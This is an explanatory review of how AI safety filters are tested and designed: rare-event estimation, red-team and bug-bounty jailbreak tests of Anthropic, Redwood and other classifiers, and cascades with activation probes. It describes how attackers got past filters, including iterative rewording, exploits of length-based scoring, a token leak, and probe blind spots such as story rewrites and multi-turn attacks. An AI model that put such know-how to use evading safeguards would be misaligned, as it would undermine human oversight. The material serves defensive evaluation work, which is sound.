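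The tester needs a known distribution of inputs and a score *s* that shows how close each input comes to a failure, with *s* ≥ 0 meaning that it fails. The procedure then goes like this:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 inputs at random and score them.
2. Set a level that only the highest-scoring tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy by a series of small random moves, rejecting any that take it below the level. An acceptance rule keeps the inputs in proportion to their original probabilities.
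5. Set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived each step:

P(*s* ≥ 0) = P(*s* ≥ L₁) × P(*s* ≥ L₂ given *s* ≥ L₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ 0 given *s* ≥ the level before)

If a tenth of the copies survive each step, reaching an event with a probability of one in a billion takes nine steps. If each copy makes 20 moves between levels, this requires about 160,000 evaluations of the network, whereas random sampling would require billions. If failure is impossible, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. They found that the method could match formal verification on benchmark problems, where verification tries to prove that no failure exists, and that it also worked on larger networks.

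The method is hard to apply to a text filter. In one of the team's examples, the inputs are slightly altered images, which keep the original image's label. Changing a few words in a story can add or remove an injury, so a person would have to relabel the text after each change. An automated judge could replace the person, but it would have to be better than the filter, since any errors the two shared would stay hidden.

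*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) splits answers while a model is still writing them, instead of editing text. Suppose the model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and two look like they might become harmful. The method might generate 500 continuations of these two and 500 of the rest. The two suspicious answers still have a total weight of 0.002, so each of their continuations has a weight of 0.000004. If ten of those continuations are harmful and no others are, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000.

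The weights make the estimate correct on average no matter how badly the method guesses which beginnings are dangerous, though bad guesses make it noisier. In the example, all 500 continuations come from two beginnings, so they provide less information than 500 independent answers would. The team bases its guesses on the model's internal activations, which again requires access to the model. On several safety tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, which needs about a million answers to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. Researchers can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes.

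### Estimating a probability without finding a case

All these methods have to find some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether that is necessary. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

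Researchers tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of Python tokens. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and the researchers measured them using about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to produce most of the tokens even once.

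Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. A third, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recorded the model's internal activations on random inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real activations gave about four billion artificial ones. Its estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. The fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

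Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombined activations. The bell curve method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. However, Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester with a real filter wouldn't know. They did this partly because their measure of error was undefined for an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the test with a measure that allows estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. They also tried multilevel splitting on the activations instead of the text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting on activations beat recombining them on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates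 counted much more, recombination won because it tended to overestimate.

For a filter against catastrophes, overestimating the miss rate is usually safer than underestimating it, and the worst error is to estimate zero when misses can happen. But splitting on activations relied on a fitted distribution of activations, and where the fit was poor, some of its estimates were far too low.

These experiments used tiny models, single-token outputs and inputs with independent tokens. A filter's verdict is also a single output, so the methods might work for filters if someone could generate realistic items that were all harmful. The FNR would then be the probability that the classifier scores a generated item below the threshold, and nobody would have to label each item. Such a generator would be difficult to build, and the estimate would apply only to the kinds of harm the generator produces.

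### Forecasting the worst case

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict how badly a model would behave on many more queries. They measured each query's probability of producing a harmful output, which can vary widely from query to query even if no harmful output appears in the test. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of queries.

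Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. It assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability moves closer to zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the worst has a 1% probability of a harmful output and the tenth worst has 0.1%. The tenth worst of 1,000 serves as an estimate of the worst of 100, so the tenfold rise has moved the base-10 logarithm from −3 to −2, a third closer to zero. If each further tenfold rise shrinks it by another third, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

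Tests on queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples.

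Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead, and found that these estimates could support accurate forecasts. Their test was easier in one way, because they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst among the other 70%, a group only about 2.3 times as large. The random split also probably put rewordings of the same question in both groups.

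A filter's operator could make a similar forecast from the lowest scores among known harmful items, which show how close the filter came to missing them. With only ten items in the fit, one unusual score could change the forecast greatly, and confidently wrong scores may not follow the same pattern as the rest. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries resemble those in the test, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

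## Testing the filter against people trying to get past it

A false negative rate (FNR) measured on random data is the chance that the filter misses a harmful item that wasn't chosen to get past it. Attackers search for items the filter misses by trying one wording after another, and they can then reuse or share whatever gets through.

Suppose one filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful items, with no pattern to the misses. Another misses only the harmful items written in one rare style, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the total. Both have an FNR of 0.1% on random data. But an attacker who stumbles on the style can use it every time, and the second filter's FNR on that attacker's items is then 100%.

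An attacker can also get past the filter just by trying many times. Redwood's baseline missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, so someone submitting random injurious snippets would have an even chance of getting one through after about 850 attempts. An attacker who can see which changes lower the score will need far fewer attempts.

### What testers measure instead

Ziegler and colleagues did not expect to prevent every failure, or to measure very low failure rates directly. They proposed two substitutes: the failure rate on items made to fool the classifier, and the difficulty of finding a new item that fools it. Testers now use several versions of these:

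- Time per success = total time spent attacking ÷ confirmed successes
- Success rate = confirmed successes ÷ queries sent
- FNR on attack data = harmful attack items that pass ÷ all harmful attack items

Testers may also measure how serious each successful attempt is, by asking someone to rate it or by comparing the answer with what the model would give without safeguards.

All these measures depend on the attackers' skill, tools, pay and patience. A figure of 20 minutes per success means little on its own, but it is useful for comparing two filters that the same people attacked in the same way.

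The FNR on attack data also depends on which filter the attackers were working against. If testers keep only the items that got past one filter, that filter has an FNR of 100% on them by construction. A different filter may catch most of them just because the attackers weren't trying to fool it.

### Timing attacks on the injury filter

Redwood's contractors took snippets that contained an injury and edited them, keeping the injury, until the score fell below the threshold. A rewriting tool showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements. The team had also tried to generate attacks with a language model, but had no automatic way to check whether the model's snippets contained an injury. The generated snippets lacked variety, and many were harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged.

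For the final test with the tool, the team collected 14 days of attacks. Each day it assigned each contractor a classifier at random, without revealing which one. The contractors' snippets had to score below the strict thresholds of about 0.002, but the team rescaled the scores on screen so that the limit always appeared as 5%. Other contractors then checked that each submitted snippet contained an injury. A smaller test measured how long attacks took without the tool.

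| Method | Baseline: minutes per success (95% interval) | Final classifier: minutes per success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training therefore doubled the time contractors needed per success with the tool, adding only 13 minutes, and multiplied it by 2.2 without the tool (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The final classifier was harder to fool in this way, but it was no stricter and not measurably more reliable on random snippets.

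The team also ran every classifier on the snippets that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had not fixed.

The injuries that got past the later classifiers were somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (the most severe and explicit), without knowing which classifier each snippet had gotten past. The worst of the ten for the baseline explicitly mentions a lost hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implies that a character's father has died. Ten snippets per classifier and one rater are weak evidence, but the trend fits the team's impression that contractors mostly submitted borderline cases.

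That impression also affects how to read the times. Because the checkers had no "Unsure" option, many borderline snippets counted as successes. The test therefore mostly measured how long it takes to find a mild or ambiguous injury that the filter misses. Finding a blatant one might have taken longer.

### A blatant injury with a score of 0.10%

The researchers found worse failures than the contractors did. One of them spent about an hour with the tool and produced a snippet in which a character unambiguously dies. After the paper came out, another took about 40 minutes to write a similar snippet, which the classifier scored at 0.10%. The strict thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter would have let it through.

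The team also found that the final classifier had learned little from the attack data. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the held-out snippets made with the tool. About two thirds of those snippets were injurious, so its FNR was at least 98%. Yet at the strict thresholds, Ziegler and colleagues had found very low FNRs on held-out attacks of the kinds each classifier was trained on.

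The two results are compatible if most of these snippets scored between 0.2% and 50%. In that case, their scores still meant "probably harmless", and the filter caught them only because the threshold was so low. Part of that success may not have come from training on attacks, because the contractors only had to get the score below 5% when they made these snippets, so some may have scored above 0.2% from the start. A low FNR on attack data can therefore come from the low threshold, as it can on ordinary data.

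The team blamed the poor fit on the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 attack examples. It also suspected that much of the measured robustness came from the classifier recognising features peculiar to the team's own attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep repeating simple tactics that worked. It had also told contractors to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline examples. The training data therefore contained few blatant injuries like the one that later got through.

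Catching the snippet that scored 0.10% would have required a threshold of 0.001 or lower. The final classifier's threshold of 0.0018 was about the lowest that the team's quality requirement allowed. A team willing to accept duller stories could have used a lower threshold and blocked this one snippet, but the attacker could then have kept editing.

One recorded session suggests that a stricter threshold might have gained little. A snippet's score started at 0.67, fell below 0.05 after 15 to 19 minutes, and reached 0.002 after 23 minutes. Making the threshold about 24 times as strict, from 0.05 to 0.0021, added only four to eight minutes. The team chose this session as an illustration, so others may have gone differently.

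An attacker keeps changing an item until its score is low enough to pass the filter. If the classifier can be confidently wrong about a blatant injury, a lower threshold may only make the attacker take longer to find that mistake, while causing more false alarms.

Seeing the score after every edit gave the contractors and researchers a big advantage over most attackers. A user of a commercial chatbot usually learns only whether the system answered, so finding a way past the filter takes longer. But some attackers have far more than 40 minutes.

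### A large test of a very strict filter

In Anthropic's first large test of its filters, attackers had two months to get past them. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious one, based on the low end of that range. The estimate relies on usage logs and participants' own reports of their time, so it may be too high.

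The attackers had to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a domain. For each question, the researchers had a model without safeguards write answers, then made a scoring list from the key information in them. An attacker's answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unguarded model. Payments rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

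None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded answer, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest, so the results depend heavily on which questions were chosen.

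Some of the apparent successes may have exploited the scoring. The best reports often reworded questions to sound innocent or drew out very long answers, which gained points through sheer length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count the report against the classifier. A user would still have received those tokens, so an attack test should cover the whole deployed system.

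The largest caveat is how strict the filter was. The researchers had designed the prototype and set its thresholds for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They later built a filter for the same restricted content that refused about 1.74%. They tested it by replaying a sample of the prompts that attackers had written against the prototype. It let through fewer successful attacks than the prototype, but the researchers note that no red-teamer had targeted it. This matters because the final version of the injury filter also resisted attacks aimed at earlier classifiers, yet contractors needed only 26 minutes to find a new attack.

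### What a result at one threshold implies about another

With a single classifier, any item that gets past a strict filter would also get past a looser one, because an item that scores below the strict threshold also scores below the looser one. But even if nothing gets past the strict filter in testing, many items may score between the two thresholds and get past the looser filter. Operators should therefore test at the loosest setting they might use, because a good result there also holds for stricter settings.

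The gap can be large. Suppose that scores follow the bell curves used earlier and that nearly all of Claude.ai's traffic is harmless, so the prototype's FPR was about 44%. If the prototype missed 1% of attack items at that setting, it would miss about 36% at an FPR of 1.74%. If it missed only 0.1%, it would miss about 13% at the lower FPR. To keep the FNR unchanged at the lower FPR, a new classifier would have to separate harmless and attack items by about two more standard deviations.

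Attack items probably don't follow a bell curve, and Anthropic changed both the classifier and the thresholds. The newer filter may have improved enough to make up for being looser. Replayed attacks and automated tests provide some evidence of this, but finding out how hard the filter is to beat requires testing it against people who are trying to get past it.

In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited the public to attack a filter that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. They had to clear eight questions in turn. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. The researchers judged one of the four strategies universal and another borderline.

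The public test of this filter produced one universal success in about 3,700 hours, and the test of the prototype produced none in about 4,720. This difference doesn't show that the filter was weaker than the prototype. If both were equally easy to beat, a single success would have a 44% chance of falling in the public test. The two tests also had different questions, attackers and rules, and the published results don't include a refusal rate for the filter in the public test.

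The dates of the successes are more informative because attackers learn as they go, so their success rate can rise. If the rate were constant, finding no successes in 4,720 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one per 1,600 hours. But if the public test had stopped after five days, its result would have been perfect, and within two more days four people had cleared every level.

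The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The researchers also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in ordinary use they could investigate people who repeatedly trigger the filter and fix weaknesses as they find them.

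### Whether a partial success matters

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the goal of the first test was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they are most worried about non-experts, who would need reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a person has to complete every step of a process. A detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed one gives 50%. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume that the filtered model gives a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

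0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, without the filter and 0.77^50, or about 1 in 470,000, with it, which is about a 36,000-fold reduction. The researchers' own simulation gave a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

Over five steps, however, the same assumptions give less than a threefold reduction. The benefit in the model comes almost entirely from the number of steps and the assumption that a person who gets a step wrong can't go back and ask again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real users could recover from some mistakes, and they call the model illustrative. Willison's objection is therefore strongest where a few good answers are enough to cause harm, and a test for that kind of harm should count every success.

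### Counting successes per query

The later tests do count some partial successes. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the score of an unguarded answer. They compared four filters, all guarding against the same broad class of weapons questions:

| Filter | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Per million queries | Production traffic refused |
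|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer scored separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer scored together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

These filters all refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, unlike the 2025 prototype. The attack results therefore apply to filters that a company could run, and differences in strictness are too small to explain much of the improvement.

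The final system's success rate is 3.7 times lower than that of the oldest design. But it comes from one success, and the filters received very different numbers of queries. Suppose both systems were equally easy to beat and every query had the same independent chance of success. The final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries sent to the two, so each of the 14 successes would have a 22.2% chance of being against it. The chance of seeing one or none there is

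0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

A difference at least this favourable to the new system would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from less than 1% of the older system's rate to about 180% of it.

The evidence is somewhat better for the change shared by the three newer filters, which score the answer together with its prompt. Attackers got past these filters 8 times in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 times in 695,000 for the older design. By the same calculation, luck alone would produce a split at least this favourable about 4.5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because nobody planned the grouping before seeing the results.

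Both calculations also overstate the evidence, because the queries weren't independent. An attacker sends many versions of the same idea, and someone who has found one weakness is more likely to find another. A few skilled people could have found most of the 13 vulnerabilities. If so, the results would depend more on which filter those people attacked than on how many queries each filter received.

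The tests also changed over time. The oldest design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the final system Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference between the first two models affected the comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two filters, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted reward money towards universal jailbreaks. They also gave attackers practice questions with scoring lists.

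Those changes probably helped attackers, which would make the newer filters' results more impressive. But the researchers also stopped charging participants credits for queries, which may have led people to send more queries that had little chance of working and so lowered the success rate per query. To limit such distortions, the count excludes anyone who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused, since they may have been using the free access for something else.

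### Discovery times and universal successes

Cunningham and colleagues also asked successful attackers how long each attack had taken to develop. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest success against any of the other three filters. This comparison is biased in favour of the final system, because the fastest of 13 successes will usually be faster than a single success, even if the filters are equally hard to beat. Successes against the third filter took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one against the final system.

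These discovery times also aren't comparable with Redwood's 26 minutes, which is all the time spent attacking, including time that led nowhere, divided by the number of successes. Measured that way, the final system's one vulnerability took an estimated 1,736 hours to find. The 30 hours are only what the successful attacker reported. The total is more relevant to someone deciding whether to attack, and the 30 hours to someone worried about a determined expert.

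The clearest difference is in universal jailbreaks. Four attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and took 27 hours each on average. One attack on the second filter did the same and took 100 hours, and none succeeded to that degree against the final system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 summary, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation. That is probably the one from the public test, and the summary leaves out the four from the later retest.

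No attack on the third filter in the bounty programme got the model to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This claim is narrower than saying that no attack reached half that detail, because an attack had to extract more to count as a success. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this filter, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

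A successful attack may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had worked against the oldest design to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could develop strategies that weaken the model less.

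Attackers in the bounty programme succeeded against the third filter almost exactly as often as against the second, and less than half as often as against the oldest design. Those results gave no sign that experts with automated tools could find universal jailbreaks for the third filter. Participants in the same programme found no universal jailbreaks for the final system, but this is much weaker evidence about better-equipped attackers than about those with similar skills, tools and rewards.

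## Making false alarms cheaper

A filter can use a lower threshold if a false alarm does less harm than a refused answer would. To reduce that harm, the system can redraw blocked outputs, hand flagged requests to a weaker model, or ask a person to check them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described filters that send flagged content to a second, more careful classifier.

### The arithmetic of two stages

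In a two-stage filter, or cascade, a cheap classifier with a very low threshold scores everything. It lets most items through and escalates the rest to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones. Of the items it receives, the second stage catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. For the whole system,

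share caught = 0.99 × 0.95 = 94%

FPR = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

If 1 in 1,000 of a million requests is harmful, the first stage escalates about 101,000 requests to the second. The second stage blocks about 940 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The first stage misses 10 harmful requests and the second misses about 50.

The second stage cannot catch the ten harmful items that the first stage missed, because only flagged items reach it. If the first stage caught only 80% of harmful items, the system could catch at most 80%, however good the second stage was. The first threshold therefore has to be very low.

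Lowering the first stage's threshold further eventually gains little. If the first stage caught 99.9% of harmful items by flagging 30% of harmless ones, the system would catch 94.9% instead of 94.0%, and the second stage would have about three times as many items to check. Lowering the second stage's threshold would help more. If the first stage kept its original threshold and the second stage caught 98% of the harmful items it received while wrongly blocking 5% of the harmless ones, the system would catch 97% at an FPR of 0.5%.

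The second stage's error rates must be measured on escalated items, which are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Suppose the second-stage classifier would wrongly block 0.5% of all harmless items if used alone, and the first stage flags 10% of harmless items, including all of those. The second stage then wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless items it receives, and the system's FPR is still 0.5%. The first stage reduces false alarms only if it lets through some harmless items that the second would have blocked.

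A cascade can't catch more than the stronger classifier would alone at the same threshold. Its advantage is that the stronger classifier runs on only a fraction of the traffic, so an operator can use a better one that would be impractical to run on all of it.

### Anthropic's successive designs

The four filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested against attackers also needed very different amounts of computing. In the compute column, 100 is the amount needed by the team's rebuilt version of Anthropic's 2025 design.

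| Design | Traffic the main classifier reads | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer scored separately (2025 design) | All | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer scored together | All | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a smaller classifier first | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The original 2025 filter added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, so the rebuilt baseline already caused far fewer refusals. The original also increased compute by 23.7%. If the rebuilt version added about as much, the final system would add less than 1%. The designs guarded different Claude models, so the small differences in refusal rates between the newer designs mean little.

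Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Scoring the answer together with its prompt took 50% more computation, because a larger model now processed the answers. But attackers succeeded less often per query at the same false-alarm rate, which suggests a better ROC curve.

The two-stage design set its two thresholds by different rules. The second stage was allowed to flag up to 0.1% of WildChat when run alone. The first stage's threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. Attackers succeeded about as often per query as they had against the single classifier, so the two-stage filter needed less compute but wasn't measurably better at stopping attacks.

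The cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but not all of that came from having two stages. An updated second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8. The smaller classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one, but it read everything. Its share of the total was therefore about

0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10 × 1) = 77%

Eliminating escalation entirely would have cut the system's cost by only another 23%, so a large further reduction required a much cheaper first stage.

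### A probe on the model's activations

The final system's first stage is a linear probe. As an LLM processes text, it calculates lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because the LLM already calculates the activations, the probe needs very little extra computing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

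The probe scores every token, and a single high score could stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the average raw score over 16 tokens. If the probe flags any average above zero, fifteen tokens at −2 and one at +10 don't trigger a flag, because their average is −1.25, but sixteen tokens at +1 do. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so it needs to store only one number. Much longer windows worked less well, perhaps because they diluted short harmful passages.

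The training method also had to handle answers that start harmlessly but may turn harmful later. Each training exchange has a single label, but the probe has to score it before it is complete. If two exchanges have the same harmless beginning and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that beginning towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. This removed the penalty for scoring the beginning as harmless and heavily penalised a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

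They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the previous design and almost as well as the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. That would be a serious fault if each flag led to a refusal, but it matters much less when a flag only leads to another check.

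### Why two different classifiers help

When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system decides by combining the raw scores of the probe (weighted 0.55) and the second classifier (weighted 0.45). In the test on recorded attacks, this kind of combination did substantially better than either one alone.

The bell-curve model shows why. Suppose two equally good classifiers have a discriminability of *d*, and their random errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores has a discriminability of

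*d* × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

If *d* is 3, each classifier alone misses 25% of harmful items at an FPR of 1%. At the same FPR, their average misses 23% if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, 13% if it is 0.5 and 2.8% if the errors are independent. Averaging two copies of the same classifier doesn't reduce the miss rate.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Combining two separate classifiers helped less than combining the probe with a separate classifier. These results slightly overstate the benefit of combining, because the team chose each pair's weights on the same attacks it used to score the pair. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

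In the final design, a flag from the probe only sends the input to a second classifier, so a false alarm does little harm. Combining the two scores also improves the ROC curve for the inputs the probe escalates. But an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the second classifier.

On the recorded attacks, a cascade of this kind did better than the separate classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute, which implies that it escalated about 1% of exchanges. In production, the probe escalated 5.5%. An operator has good reason to escalate more than a test on old attacks requires, because the probe may give new attacks lower scores.

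### Sorting by topic first

The first stage can sort content by topic without judging harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a filter meant to stop the agent from helping with biological weapons. A fast classifier checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category, if any, it fits in a written list of biological threats, and whether the user can see it. The filter checks users' messages, the results the agent gets from outside tools, and the final answer.

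| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content within biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose the first threshold to give a recall (the share of relevant items caught) of at least 95% on a sample resembling production traffic. If 5% of traffic is about biology, the classifier would escalate about 6.5% of all traffic. Roughly a quarter of the escalated traffic would be about something else, and those false alarms would only lead to a second check.

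The product of the two recall figures, 80%, doesn't measure the share of dangerous content the system catches. The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on all biology content, and instructions for a weapon may be easier or harder to recognise than the rest. The monitor's 83.8% comes from deliberately hard examples, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline scientific questions. About one in three of the hard examples it flagged should have been allowed.

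Sorting by topic makes each flag cheaper. The first stage would be a poor classifier of harm, because it treats a school biology question and a request for a weapon the same way. Any improvement in judging harm has to come from the reasoning model, which would be more expensive to run on all traffic. The design can miss a dangerous request that doesn't look like biology. Cunningham and colleagues instead designed their first stage to detect attempts to get past the safeguards, though disguises can fool that kind of classifier too.

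### Sending the uncertain cases

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes work as a first stage for the broader task of detecting conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ones in which someone needs sound medical advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from artificial conversations, then tested them mostly on real ones.

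At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best LLM caught 55%. Neither is good enough to be the sole basis for refusing requests. The researchers argue that an FPR of 20% to 40% could be acceptable if a flag only triggers further analysis. Under the bell-curve model, a probe that catches 43% at an FPR of 1% would catch about 90% at 20% and 97% at 40%, but the further analysis would then have to cover a large part of the traffic.

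The cascade sends the LLM the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, rather than those with the highest scores, and averages the LLM's score with the probe's. If the probe is confident that a conversation is high-stakes or harmless, the LLM's score is less likely to change the classification.

The median works as a guide because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. On traffic where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the median item is an ordinary harmless one, so this rule would send the wrong conversations to the second stage. An operator would have to choose the range around the decision threshold instead.

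Some of the gain came from a better ROC curve. Adding a small LLM that was worse than the probe still improved the result, so the two were making different mistakes. But no cascade did better than running the strongest LLM, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, on every input. A cascade with that model helped by using less compute.

The probe was also sensitive to individual words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". A second stage could correct that false alarm, but it might never receive a high-stakes request that the probe scored too low. For example, the probe gave a request for help with harassment a lower score because it came after a request for a holiday itinerary in Barcelona.

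### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its public Gemini models. They compared their chosen probe with an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same task.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
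|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

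The probe did better on some kinds of prompt and the LLM on others, so combining them could help. In the cascade, the probe lets through prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to the LLM. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the LLM alone, although the error bars were wide and overlapped. If the probe gives a harmless prompt a high score, the cascade blocks it without a second check.

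Kramár and colleagues put much of their work into improving the probe's ROC curve on very long prompts. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of long attacks, because the harmful part was a tiny fraction of the text. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The chosen probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. By the bell-curve formula, *d* on long prompts rose from about 0.2 with the simple probe to 4.1 with the chosen one.

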